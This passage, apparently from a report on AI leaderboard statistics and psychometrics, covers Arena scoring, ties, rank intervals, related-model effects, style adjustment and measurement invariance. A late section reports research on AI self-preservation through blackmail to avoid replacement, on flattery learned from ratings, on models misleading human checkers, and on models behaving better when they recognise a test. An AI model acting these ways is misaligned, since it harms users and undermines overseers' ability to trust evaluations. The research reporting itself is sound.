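A system with a 10-point lead over another wins 51.4% of the votes between them, excluding ties, which is 1.44 percentage points more than half. When two systems are nearly equal, the 95% interval for the win share extends 1.96 × 0.5 ÷ √n on either side, where n is the number of votes between them. It takes about 4,600 votes to bring that margin below 0.0144.

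Even then, the observed share will fall below 51.4% about half the time, in which case the interval will include 50%. The organisers need about 9,500 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the lead. A 5-point lead takes four times as many votes to detect as a 10-point one.

Few pairs get that many. Arena's 9.2 million text votes average about 100 per possible pair of its 427 systems, and many systems never met because they were on the site at different times. The model therefore relies heavily on indirect evidence, such as how two systems did against the same opponents. On 22 November, the top system on Arena's text board led the second by 7 points, which implies a win share of 51.0%, and the fifteenth by 34 points, which implies 54.9%.

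Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), its policy for listing systems, requires at least 1,000 votes and says that most systems have more. With 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the 95% interval extends about 22 points on either side of a system's score, even if the opponents' scores are known exactly. The gap between first and sixth place on the November board was 23 points.

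### Ties

The Bradley–Terry model does not account for ties. Organisers can drop them or count each one as half a win for both systems. Huang and colleagues describe the second option as Arena's method. Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the model adds a term for ties.

How ties are counted can change the scores considerably. Suppose A wins 45.3% of its votes against B, loses 22.7% and ties the rest. Without the ties, A wins at odds of 2 to 1 and leads by 120 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each system gives A a 61.3% share and reduces its lead to 80 points. If the organisers also treat "both are bad" as a tie, the rise in those votes over time will make the systems look closer together.

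### Intervals and ranks

Arena once calculated its confidence intervals by resampling the votes many times and refitting the model each time. In July 2025, it replaced this method with a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with far less computation. It also began giving more weight to votes on pairs of systems that are rarely compared, so that frequently shown systems don't dominate the fit. This weighting makes the intervals wider.

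Arena now publishes two kinds of rank. The raw rank is the system's place in order of score. The rank spread runs from the best to the worst place that the intervals allow:

- best rank = 1 + the number of systems whose whole interval lies above this system's interval
- worst rank = 1 + the number of other systems whose interval reaches above the bottom of this one's

| System | Score | Interval | Raw rank | Rank spread |
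|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 1,494 to 1,506 | 1 | 1 to 2 |
| B | 1,491 | 1,486 to 1,496 | 2 | 1 to 2 |
| C | 1,478 | 1,472 to 1,484 | 3 | 3 to 3 |

A and B count as tied because their intervals overlap, but this test can miss real differences. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin of error for their difference is √(6² + 5²) = 7.8 points. A's 9-point lead is larger than that, so it is statistically significant.

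### The red bus and the blue bus

All of these intervals assume that one score per system is the right model. The best-known objection to Luce's axiom comes from the economist Gérard Debreu, whose 1960 example used music recordings. Later writers retold it with buses. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. The axiom requires the odds between car and red bus to stay even, so each of the three options should get a third of the commuters. In reality, the drivers would keep driving and the bus passengers would split between the two buses.

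Arena shows only two replies at a time, so a third option can't split the vote, but near-copies still cause a related problem. Suppose a developer updates a chatbot so that it makes slightly fewer mistakes but otherwise writes as before. When voters compare the two versions, the mistakes are almost the only difference, so the new version usually wins. When they compare either version with a very different chatbot, taste in tone and layout matters more, and the improvement is harder to see.

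Thurstone's model can represent this because it allows correlated errors. Suppose the versions' scores differ by 0.5 and the error in each impression has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, the better version wins 64% of the time. If their correlation is 0.5, much of the error cancels and the better version wins 69% of the time.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this pattern in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. They sorted pairs of models by how closely they were related, using public names and documents. They then let the model multiply the score difference by a different number for each kind of pair:

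log-odds = multiplier × (score of A − score of B)

Unrelated pairs have a multiplier of 1. A multiplier above 1 means that the votes are more decisive than the scores imply.

| Relationship | Number of pairs | Multiplier | 95% interval | A predicted 70% win rate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 | 76% |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 | 74% |
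| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 | 72% |

Meta's Llama 3, for example, came in a large version with 70 billion parameters and a small one with 8 billion. The large one won 64.7% of their 7,797 head-to-head votes with a winner, which corresponds to a lead of 105 points. The two models' results against the same opponents implied a win rate of only 60.3%, or a lead of 73 points.

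The multipliers stayed above 1 when the researchers changed the vote threshold, separated coding prompts from others or removed each model's first weeks on the site. Unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99, so timing doesn't seem to be the cause. The multiplier for versions is less certain than the others because related models tied more often, and it ranged from 1.19 to 1.43 depending on how the researchers treated ties. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers were 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, with much wider intervals.

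Votes were also more decisive when the wording was similar, as the theory predicts. But the same pattern could appear if voters disagree about some quality that all of a lab's models share, and Bakshi and colleagues could not distinguish between the two explanations.

To test the bus problem itself, the researchers asked four language models to choose among two or three replies. Adding a near-copy of one reply took votes mostly from that reply, but the effect was small. It was weaker and no longer clear when they compared choices within the same prompt, so part of the overall effect may arise because related models do well and badly on the same prompts.

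### Why families of models strain the axiom

Pupils taking the same exam are rarely near-copies of one another, but AI developers release models in families. Gemini 4 Carbon, Argon and Neon took the top three places on Arena's November leaderboard, and versions of Claude took places five to ten. The statistical model is worst at predicting comparisons within a family, including the one a developer cares about most, between its new version and its old one.

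This hardly affects the overall order. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for family relationships, scores moved by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. About 89% of the votes compared unrelated models, and those votes largely determine the scores. Multiplying a small gap also has little effect. For the two leading Gemini models, the largest multiplier would raise the expected win share only from 51.0% to 51.4%.

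A developer who wants to know how often a new version beats the old one should therefore have voters compare the two directly. In Bakshi and colleagues' simulations, about 260 such votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within about 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes comparing the versions with other systems kept an error of 2.5 points, however many votes were collected.

### When groups of voters disagree

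A single ranking can also fail when no two systems are alike. Suppose three equal-sized groups vote on three chatbots, and every voter is perfectly consistent.

| What the group wants | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | A | B | C |
| Warmth | B | C | A |
| Detail | C | A | B |

Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever chatbot comes first, two thirds of the voters prefer one of the others to it. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts that every pair will split 50–50, but every pair splits 67–33. More votes would make the organisers more confident in this prediction without correcting it.

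Even without a cycle, votes on pairs can hide the preferences of a large minority. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) constructs two electorates that vote on six models. In the first, 60% of voters rank the models from *a* to *f*, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second has ten small groups with more varied tastes. The vote on each pair of models splits the same way in both electorates, so the Bradley–Terry model ranks them from *a* to *f* each time. The top three include every voter's favourite in the second electorate, but in the first they are the three models that 40% of voters like least.

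The researchers propose a test for this: for any model outside the top k, no more than 1/k of the voters should prefer it to every model in the top k. In the divided electorate, the top three fails because 40% of voters prefer *f* to all three models, and the limit is 33%. Moving *f* into the top three would fix the problem. However, to find such groups of voters, the organisers need to see several choices from the same person, and the number needed grows roughly in line with k. A site whose visitors vote once or twice can't apply the method as it stands.

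### Maximal lotteries

Some researchers would give up the ranking. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds on a voting method from the 1960s that assigns each system a probability. The method chooses these probabilities so that a system drawn at random according to them wins, on average, at least half the votes against any opponent.

In the cycle above, each chatbot is chosen with probability one third. Against A, the random choice is equally likely to be A itself, which counts as 50%, B, which wins 33% of the time, or C, which wins 67% of the time. The average win rate is 50%, and the same is true against B and C.

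A maximal lottery also handles duplicate systems well. Suppose A's developer adds an identical chatbot, and every pair then gets 100 votes. C beats both copies of A and rises to 167 wins out of 300, while B loses to both and falls to 133. The Bradley–Terry model now ranks C first and B last, even though voters' preferences haven't changed. A maximal lottery divides A's third between the two copies and leaves B and C with a third each.

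But the probabilities can change abruptly with the mix of voters. In an example from Khalaf and colleagues, English-language voters prefer A to B, A to C and B to C, each by 80% to 20%. Spanish-language voters have the same preferences, except that they prefer C to A by 80% to 20%. If 51% of the votes are in English, A narrowly beats C overall and gets a probability of 100%. If that share falls to 49%, A and C get nearly 50% each, although A's Bradley–Terry score would barely change.

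The researchers therefore propose robust lotteries, with probabilities set to do best under the least favourable mix of groups. They tested these on Arena votes grouped by the language of the prompt. The ordinary lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided it among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. The robust lottery raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and slightly lowered it in the best-served ones. They got similar results on HUMAINE, grouping people by ethnicity.

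Readers lose a lot of information in exchange. A system with a probability of zero could be almost as good as the winners or far worse, so a developer in thirtieth place can't see whether its new version has improved. The organisers must also decide which groups to protect, and prompt language is only a rough proxy for the differences in taste that matter. The method is more useful than a ranking for choosing a few systems to offer a varied public, but Bradley–Terry scores are more useful for tracking progress.

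### When two votes decide first place

Huang and colleagues searched for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, removing two was enough to swap first and second place, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

| Dataset | Votes or games | Removed to change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, text chat | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
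| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 0.016% |
| Arena, images | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Arena, web development | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

The top two models on the text board were both versions of GPT-4 Turbo. The decisive votes were surprising losses by one of them to models ranked 43rd and 45th. A surprising result changes a score more than an expected one. If a model is expected to win 90% of its votes against an opponent, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

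These were the most damaging votes to lose, and accidental changes affect the ranking far less. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing up to 30 randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall order. Producing a new order with non-overlapping confidence intervals took, on average, about 13 times as many well-chosen changes as changing the order alone. The finding about two votes therefore mostly shows that the leaders were tied, as anyone who had read the intervals would already have concluded.

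The ranking from MT-bench, a test with 80 prepared questions, was much harder to change. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert judges and carefully written questions may be the reason. But MT-bench compared only six models, and rankings are generally more stable when the gaps between scores are wide, so the experts may explain less of the stability.

Sensitivity matters more when someone is trying to cheat. On the same Arena data, Oyarhoseini and colleagues could change the top-ranked system by adding nine well-chosen votes. An attacker would have to work out which anonymous system wrote each reply, but Huang and colleagues cite research showing that this is possible. Since September 2025, Arena has filtered out votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns.

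### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters tend to choose longer replies with more formatting. In August 2024, the research group that then ran Arena published a way to adjust for this, in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). It adds differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds = difference between scores + effect of style × difference in style

The method divides the difference in length between two replies by their combined length. Replies of 500 and 520 tokens (words or parts of words) therefore differ by 0.02, while replies of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. It treats the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases similarly.

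Length had the largest effect, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If these figures refer to one standard deviation of each measure, as is usual, a reply one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal reply gains 43 points and would win 56% of votes against it.

| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
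| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok 2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjustment can remove some of the effect of quality along with the effect of length, because a reply that explains its reasoning is often both longer and better. LMSYS acknowledged this and planned randomised trials of length and formatting. Style also has different effects on different tasks, which is why Arena went back to the plain model for its web search leaderboard in August 2025.

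Other adjustments are less controversial. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into comparisons. It found that voters favoured the reply on the left, and that systems had an advantage if they came from the same company as the system that wrote the earlier replies. It added a term for each effect to its ranking model. Removing the left-hand advantage discards nothing useful, because a reply's position doesn't affect its quality.

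Style is harder to classify. In Wu and Aji's *Style Over Substance*, raters judged deliberately flawed answers and gave better marks to those with factual errors than to those that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. That is plainly a bias if the score is supposed to reflect accuracy. But a numbered list of steps may help someone who has missed two loan payments more than a dense paragraph would, and a score for helpfulness should include that benefit. The case for adjusting scores for style gets weaker as the adjustment covers more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, extends it to emojis and emotional tone, but some users may want a warm tone in everyday chat.

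The organisers should therefore publish both scores and explain what each one means. The plain score predicts which system voters will choose when style can affect their choice. The adjusted score estimates which they would choose if the replies had the same length and formatting, although most voters never saw such a comparison.

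## What changes when the thing measured is a machine

Leaderboards score AI systems much as psychological tests score people. Scoring a person assumes that repeated tests would give independent results, that it is clear who took the test, that the test-takers are a sample from some population, and that testing leaves them largely unchanged. AI systems meet the first assumption better than people do, and the other three worse.

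### Testing with the memory wiped

People cannot provide the endless independent repetitions that define a true score, because they remember their earlier answers, get tired and learn. As Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002) explain in *Functional Thought Experiments*, astronomers could measure a planet's position many times and average the results. Lord and Novick could not do this with a person, so they borrowed a thought experiment that the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld published in 1959. In it, researchers ask a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, "wash his brains" and ask again. He is unsure, so his answer varies. If he says yes in 70% of endless repetitions, his true score is 0.70.

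Nobody can do this to Mr Brown, but the respect benchmark's organisers can come close with a chatbot. They open a new session, send the prompt about the missed loan payments, save the reply and start again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether such repetitions are independent, using models that made rough numerical estimates. After the researchers subtracted each model's average error on a question, the remaining errors in separate attempts had correlations between −0.010 and 0.032, as expected if the attempts were independent.

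Single answers still vary, but the errors average out as classical test theory predicts. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), models that received the same questionnaire item twice gave the same answer 70.5% of the time. Across 35 items that appeared in two questionnaires, the models' average answers correlated at 0.915. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) repeated a questionnaire after about eight months. Answers to single items correlated at 0.56 with the original ones, about the same as duplicate items within one session (0.53), so the delay added almost no variation.

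*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that chat websites may undo the memory wipe by carrying over memories or custom instructions from earlier sessions, so organisers should use the developer's programming interface instead. They also need to check that they aren't getting stored copies of old answers, a problem Anand ran into.

Raters still remember the replies they have read and judge each new one against them, so the organisers need to spread repeated replies over many raters.

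### Stable under repetition, unstable under rewording

Real users word the loan question in many ways. Suppose chatbot B's average rating varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and ratings of replies to any one wording have a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The organisers can collect 100 replies, each rated once.

| Design | Typical error in B's score for the loan situation |
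|---|---|
| One wording, 100 replies | √(0.3² + 0.8² ÷ 100) = 0.31 |
| Ten wordings, ten replies each | √(0.3² ÷ 10 + 0.8² ÷ 100) = 0.12 |

Organisers who used one wording would calculate an error of only 0.8 ÷ √100 = 0.08, because they have no data on other wordings.

In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues had 34 models always choose their most probable answer, so repeating a question would hardly ever change the result. The researchers paraphrased about 53,000 multiple-choice questions five times each. On 15% to 30% of the questions, the average model gave at least two different answers across the versions. Most models also scored lower on the paraphrases, perhaps because they had seen the original questions in training. The models' ranking changed little, with rank correlations above 0.9 on all six tests.

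*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found less stable rankings. Applying a single kind of meaning-preserving change, such as adding typing errors or spaces, altered the order of the models in 63% of cases. The two findings are compatible, because a swap between two neighbouring models is enough to alter a ranking. Among 34 models, a rank correlation of 0.9 still allows about 28 of the 561 pairs to swap. Romanou and colleagues ran each version once, so some of the changes in order are ordinary variation between runs.

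The effect also depends on the kind of rewording. For Claude Opus 4.5, the worst paraphrase lowered accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 6.5 for the worst change to individual words, such as a typing error. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), varying the instructions before 1,037 law-school admission questions changed the accuracy of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 by less than two points. But the leading models scored 97% to 99%, which left little room for a difference.

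Scoring can also produce a large effect. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Solomon Messing tried several wordings of the instructions for a general-knowledge test. Accuracy under four of them stayed between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth left out the request to answer with a letter, and many answers ran past the length limit. Counting those answers as wrong would have raised the wording's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%, even though the models' knowledge was the same.

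All these tests have correct answers, and ratings of respect may behave differently. Some of the variation may even be part of the construct. If chatbot C is ruder to people who make spelling mistakes, the organisers should report that separately as well as including it in the average.

### What counts as one system

A chatbot's name can refer to a trained model, a dated version of it, or a product with particular settings, hidden instructions and tools. In tests of agents, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* treats the test-taker as the model plus its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and manages its steps. A good scaffold raises the score, so the score reflects both the model and the scaffold.

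Messing showed how much this can matter on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests command-line work, using data from 17 models under six scaffolds. The leaderboard's published intervals counted only the variation between repeated runs of the same 89 tasks, and they did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for some models working better with certain scaffolds, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

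The organisers should choose the object that matches their claim, then vary everything the claim is supposed to cover.

| Claim | Object | What to vary |
|---|---|---|
| This release is more respectful than that one | A dated version with fixed settings | Prompts, replies and raters |
| This model is more respectful than that one | The model under many set-ups | The same, plus settings and instructions |
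| Customers of this product get respectful replies | Whatever the company provides under that name | The same, plus dates |

A model's name does not reliably identify the version that was tested. In April 2025, Meta advertised that an experimental chat version of its model Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. The publicly downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Arena then revised its rules, because readers had reasonably assumed that the score described the model they could use.

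A company can also change a system without renaming it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. A respect benchmark that collected ratings throughout that week would have combined ratings of two different versions under one name.

Suppose a chatbot collects 3,000 votes while its score is 1,500. Its developer then improves it by 40 points without telling anyone, and it collects 1,000 more votes. The fitted score will be about 1,510, which describes neither version, and each new vote will make the published interval narrower. The organisers should therefore use dated versions where they can and record the settings. They can also send the same few prompts every week, and start a new entry if the replies change by more than they usually do.

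### A sample without a population

Researchers use a sample of test-takers to estimate a benchmark's reliability, to estimate the difficulty of a question in a Rasch model, and to run factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying properties behind many answers. If a psychologist tests 1,000 randomly chosen British adults, the results describe British adults. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask what the equivalent population of AI models would be. They point to a leaderboard with about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few pretrained ones. Anyone with enough computing power could add hundreds more by slightly retraining a free model.

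Related models also provide less information than their number suggests. Suppose researchers test 40 models, eight from each of five families, and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.8. The formula for effective raters, applied family by family, gives the number of unrelated models that would estimate the average score as precisely:

effective number = 40 ÷ (1 + (8 − 1) × 0.8) = 40 ÷ 6.6 ≈ 6

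If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average is 10 ÷ √6.06 = 4.1 points, rather than 10 ÷ √40 = 1.6 points. Adding more models from the same families would hardly help, since even 800 in each family would raise the effective number of models only from 6.06 to 6.25. Reliability estimates are also less precise, because they depend on how much the models differ, and most of that variation comes from just five families.

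The example assumes that different families are independent, which is optimistic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied 71 models on questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

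Model names do not always show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. Grouping models by company may therefore put closely related models in different groups.

Other studies disagree about how much families matter. *Hidden Clones* (2026) compared 17 models that process images and text. Their results on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference between the two. It also notes that mistakes in an answer key would make models appear to share errors. These correlations describe which questions models get wrong, not their overall scores, so researchers cannot put them directly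 into the formula above.

People's errors seem to be less alike than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The human values come from other research that used different questions, so the comparison is rough.

The missing population matters much less for a comparison between two chatbots. If B scores 0.4 points above C with a standard error of 0.15, that result does not depend on which other models exist. For this reason, Messing treats the models as a fixed set and generalises only over things such as items and wordings. The organisers need a population of models for claims about the benchmark itself, such as that its reliability is 0.90, or that respect and helpfulness are separate properties.

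### Sixty questions and 591 models

*Psychometrically derived 60-question benchmarks* (2025) used the results of 591 language models to shorten three tests, of common sense, language understanding and school mathematics, from thousands of questions to about 60 each. The estimated reliabilities were 0.96 to 0.99, and the short versions correlated with the full ones at about 0.90.

A sample of 591 models may make these estimates look more certain than they are. If the models came from 30 families of equal size, with a within-family correlation of 0.8, they would provide about as much information as 37 unrelated models.

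Reliability also depends on the range of models, as it did for the chatbots. A test with a reliability of 0.96 among models whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 points has a reliability of only 0.31 among leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 4 points.

A reliability of 0.95 can even come from a single difference between two groups. Suppose half the models descend from one that saw the answers in training, so they get each of 60 questions right 95% of the time. The other half get each one right 50% of the time, and within each group the answers are independent. Any two questions then have a correlation of 0.25 across the whole sample, because models from the first group tend to get both right. A standard formula gives the reliability:

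reliability = 60 × 0.254 ÷ (1 + 59 × 0.254) = 0.95

The test reliably separates models that saw the answers from models that did not, but it cannot rank the models within either group, where all the differences are due to chance. This shows why the researchers' figure cannot rule out such groups among the 591 models, though it does not show that the groups existed.

Their two main results are also less consistent than they seem. If a short test has a reliability of 0.99 and measures the same thing as a highly reliable long one, their scores should correlate at close to 0.99. A correlation of 0.90 suggests that the short test measures something slightly different, or that many models bunch together at the top or bottom of one version. The short tests may still be good enough for sorting a wide range of models cheaply.

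### Entering many versions and keeping the best

People can prepare for a test and sometimes retake it, but an AI developer can enter ten versions of a system at once and release the one with the highest score. Even if all ten are equally good, the winner will look better than it is, because the developer picked the version with the luckiest votes.

Suppose each version's score has a standard error of 8 points and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard errors, so the top-scoring version looks about 12 points (1.54 × 8) better than it is.

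| Equal versions tested | Average advantage of the best one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4.5 points |
| 5 | 9.3 points |
| 10 | 12.3 points |
| 27 | 16.0 points |

If the versions do differ, part of the advantage is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 6 points. The observed scores then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10, and the best of ten will look 15.4 points better than the average version. The true scores account for 36% of the variance, so about 5.5 of those points are real improvement and 9.9 are luck.

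Organisers can remove the luck by discarding the test votes and scoring the released version on new ones. If they instead keep the 2,000 test votes and add 6,000 new ones, the 12-point advantage shrinks to about 3.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

In the April 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues accused Arena of allowing this kind of selection. According to Messing, their main findings were that Meta tested 27 private versions on Arena before it launched Llama 4, that companies could withdraw unfavourable scores, and that developers of closed models received 61.4% of the data from all votes. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

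Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to limit private testing and stop companies from withdrawing scores. Arena disputed the accusation of unfairness, replying that every developer was free to submit more models and that a company did not harm others by testing more versions than they did. It also saw no point in publishing scores for unreleased models that the public could not try.

The reply addresses fairness between companies better than accuracy. Even if every developer tested ten versions, all the new scores would be too high compared with those of older systems. Whether that matters depends on how many votes each score uses. Messing estimates that the best of 27 equally good versions would gain 45 points with about 163 votes each, but only 10 with 3,464, the median number for a model at its launch on Arena. On the November 2026 board, 10 points was still more than the gap between first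 and second place.

Human votes have an advantage here over ratings from a single language model, because more data reduces the luck in human votes but doesn't change a model rater's peculiarities. In the same projection, a developer testing 27 versions would gain 41 points with one model rater and one set of instructions. Averaging over three raters and five sets of instructions would cut the gain to 7 points.

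Arena has since changed how it weights and filters votes, but private testing continues. To judge a new top-ranked model, readers would need to know how many versions its developer tested and how many of the votes came after the developer chose that version.

### Training on people's approval

Developers can also use ratings to train the system, which creates a different problem from picking a version that scored well by luck. New votes would reveal the luck, but if a system has learned to please a certain kind of voter, new votes from the same kind of voter will confirm its high score.

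Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on prompts from Arena. Its win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, with no similar gain on a general-knowledge test. A language model judged the replies, so the experiment does not measure how much the win rate would have risen with human voters.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design* explains why new questions don't stop developers from tuning their models to a benchmark. A benchmark has a construct it is meant to measure, a source of questions, and the particular questions in use. Replacing the questions makes memorising the old ones useless, but developers can still learn what kind of question the source produces. In a crowd-rated benchmark, they can also learn the crowd's taste, even without access to the benchmark, by hiring similar people as raters.

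That taste includes a preference for replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed the human preference data that developers use for training. Whether a reply matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred. People also sometimes chose a well-written reply that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one.

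The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed the effect in a real product. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some expert testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the good results from trials with a small number of users. It had also changed other parts of the training, so the ratings may not explain all of the flattery.

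Training a model on human approval can also make its mistakes harder to see. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), where people had a few minutes to check each answer. The training did not make the models more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. The share accepted rose from 41% to 65% for reading questions and from 30% to 48% for programming tasks.

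Evidence that a benchmark is valid can therefore go out of date. Suppose the respect scores match users' own reports when the benchmark launches. Developers then train on the ratings, their chatbots learn to open with "great question", and the scores rise even though users don't feel better treated. The organisers should repeat the comparison after each major release, using reports that developers have not trained on.

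### When a prompt looks like a test

People often behave better when they know someone is watching, so psychologists sometimes disguise the purpose of a test. AI systems can also pick up signs of a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model would have ranked the test example as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group.

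A model's behaviour can vary with whether it says it is being tested. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 could blackmail a fictional executive to avoid being replaced. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that the situation was a test. This comparison alone doesn't prove that recognising the test caused the difference, because whatever made a run seem real could also have made blackmail more likely.

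Later work gives better evidence that recognising a test causes a model to behave differently. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers suppressed patterns inside the model that they had linked to recognising tests. Misaligned behaviour then increased in some of their scenarios, though they could not rule out that the suppression had other effects.

These experiments concern serious misconduct, so they don't establish that chatbots are equally selective about manners. But a prompt such as "I have missed two loan payments. What should I do?" is tidier than most real messages, and a chatbot may answer it more carefully. The organisers could ask users for permission to rate replies from their real conversations, then compare those ratings with the benchmark ratings. They would need to match the conversations by topic and length, since real users may bring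 harder problems.

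## Comparing machines with people and reading scores as traits

Suppose chatbot B averages 4.1 out of 5 on a respect benchmark that avoids all these problems. Readers might take the score to mean that a crowd judged B's replies respectful, that B tends to write respectful replies, or that B is respectful in the way a person can be. These claims need different evidence, so a benchmark can support one without supporting the others.

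### What each claim needs

The claim "A crowd judged these replies respectful" is about existing texts. Supporting it requires raters who represent the right population and enough ratings to keep the margin of error small.

The claim that B tends to write respectful replies also covers replies that nobody has rated. To support it, the organisers need varied prompts and wordings, several replies to each, and evidence that B behaves the same way outside the test. They can check the claim by using it to predict new results. If B beat C by 0.4 points in March, B should still lead in April with new prompts and new raters, provided neither system has changed. The organisers can make this claim without assuming anything about why B writes as it does.

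The claim "chatbot B is respectful in the way a person is" assumes much more. We expect a colleague who listens patiently in meetings to speak fairly of absent people too. Psychologists call such a lasting disposition a trait, and they infer it from how these behaviours correlate across many people. The same behaviours may not correlate in chatbots. B could write considerate replies to customers, then describe those customers with contempt when an employee asks for a summary of the complaints. To support the claim, researchers would have to find that the behaviours follow the same pattern across AI systems as across people, and that ratings reflect the trait in the same way for both.

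### Measurement invariance

A test has measurement invariance if it relates to the trait in the same way in every group. In their 2026 position paper, Sühr and colleagues apply a definition that the psychometrician William Meredith published in 1993:

F(answers | trait, group) = F(answers | trait)

F is the distribution of answers, and the bar means "given". Once we know someone's level of the trait, knowing their group should not help us predict their answers any better. If a person and a chatbot are equally respectful, raters should be equally likely to give their replies a 1, a 2 and so on.

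Researchers usually test weaker conditions, using a simple equation for each question:

answer = intercept + loading × trait + error

The intercept is the expected answer when the trait is zero, which usually represents the average. The loading is how much the expected answer changes when the trait rises by one unit. Each stricter form of invariance requires more of the equation to be the same in both groups.

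| Form | What must be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Loadings | How strongly the trait relates to other things |
| Scalar | Loadings and intercepts | The groups' averages as well |
| Strict | Loadings, intercepts and error variances | The spread of the groups' scores as well |

Two groups can have equal total scores even when the questions' loadings differ between them. Suppose raters judge customer-service replies written by people and by chatbots on two questions, one about courteous wording and one about attention to the customer's situation. The trait is measured in standard deviations, and the errors average zero.

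| Author | Courtesy | Attention | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3 + 0.5 × trait | 3 + 0.5 × trait | 6 + trait |
| Chatbots | 3 + 0.9 × trait | 3 + 0.1 × trait | 6 + trait |

A person and a chatbot that are both one standard deviation above average each get a total of 7, but the person gets 3.5 for courtesy and 3.5 for attention to customers, while the chatbot gets 3.9 and 3.1. A company that switches to a higher-scoring chatbot will get more courteous wording but hardly any more attention to its customers, so the "trait" in chatbots may be little more than courtesy.

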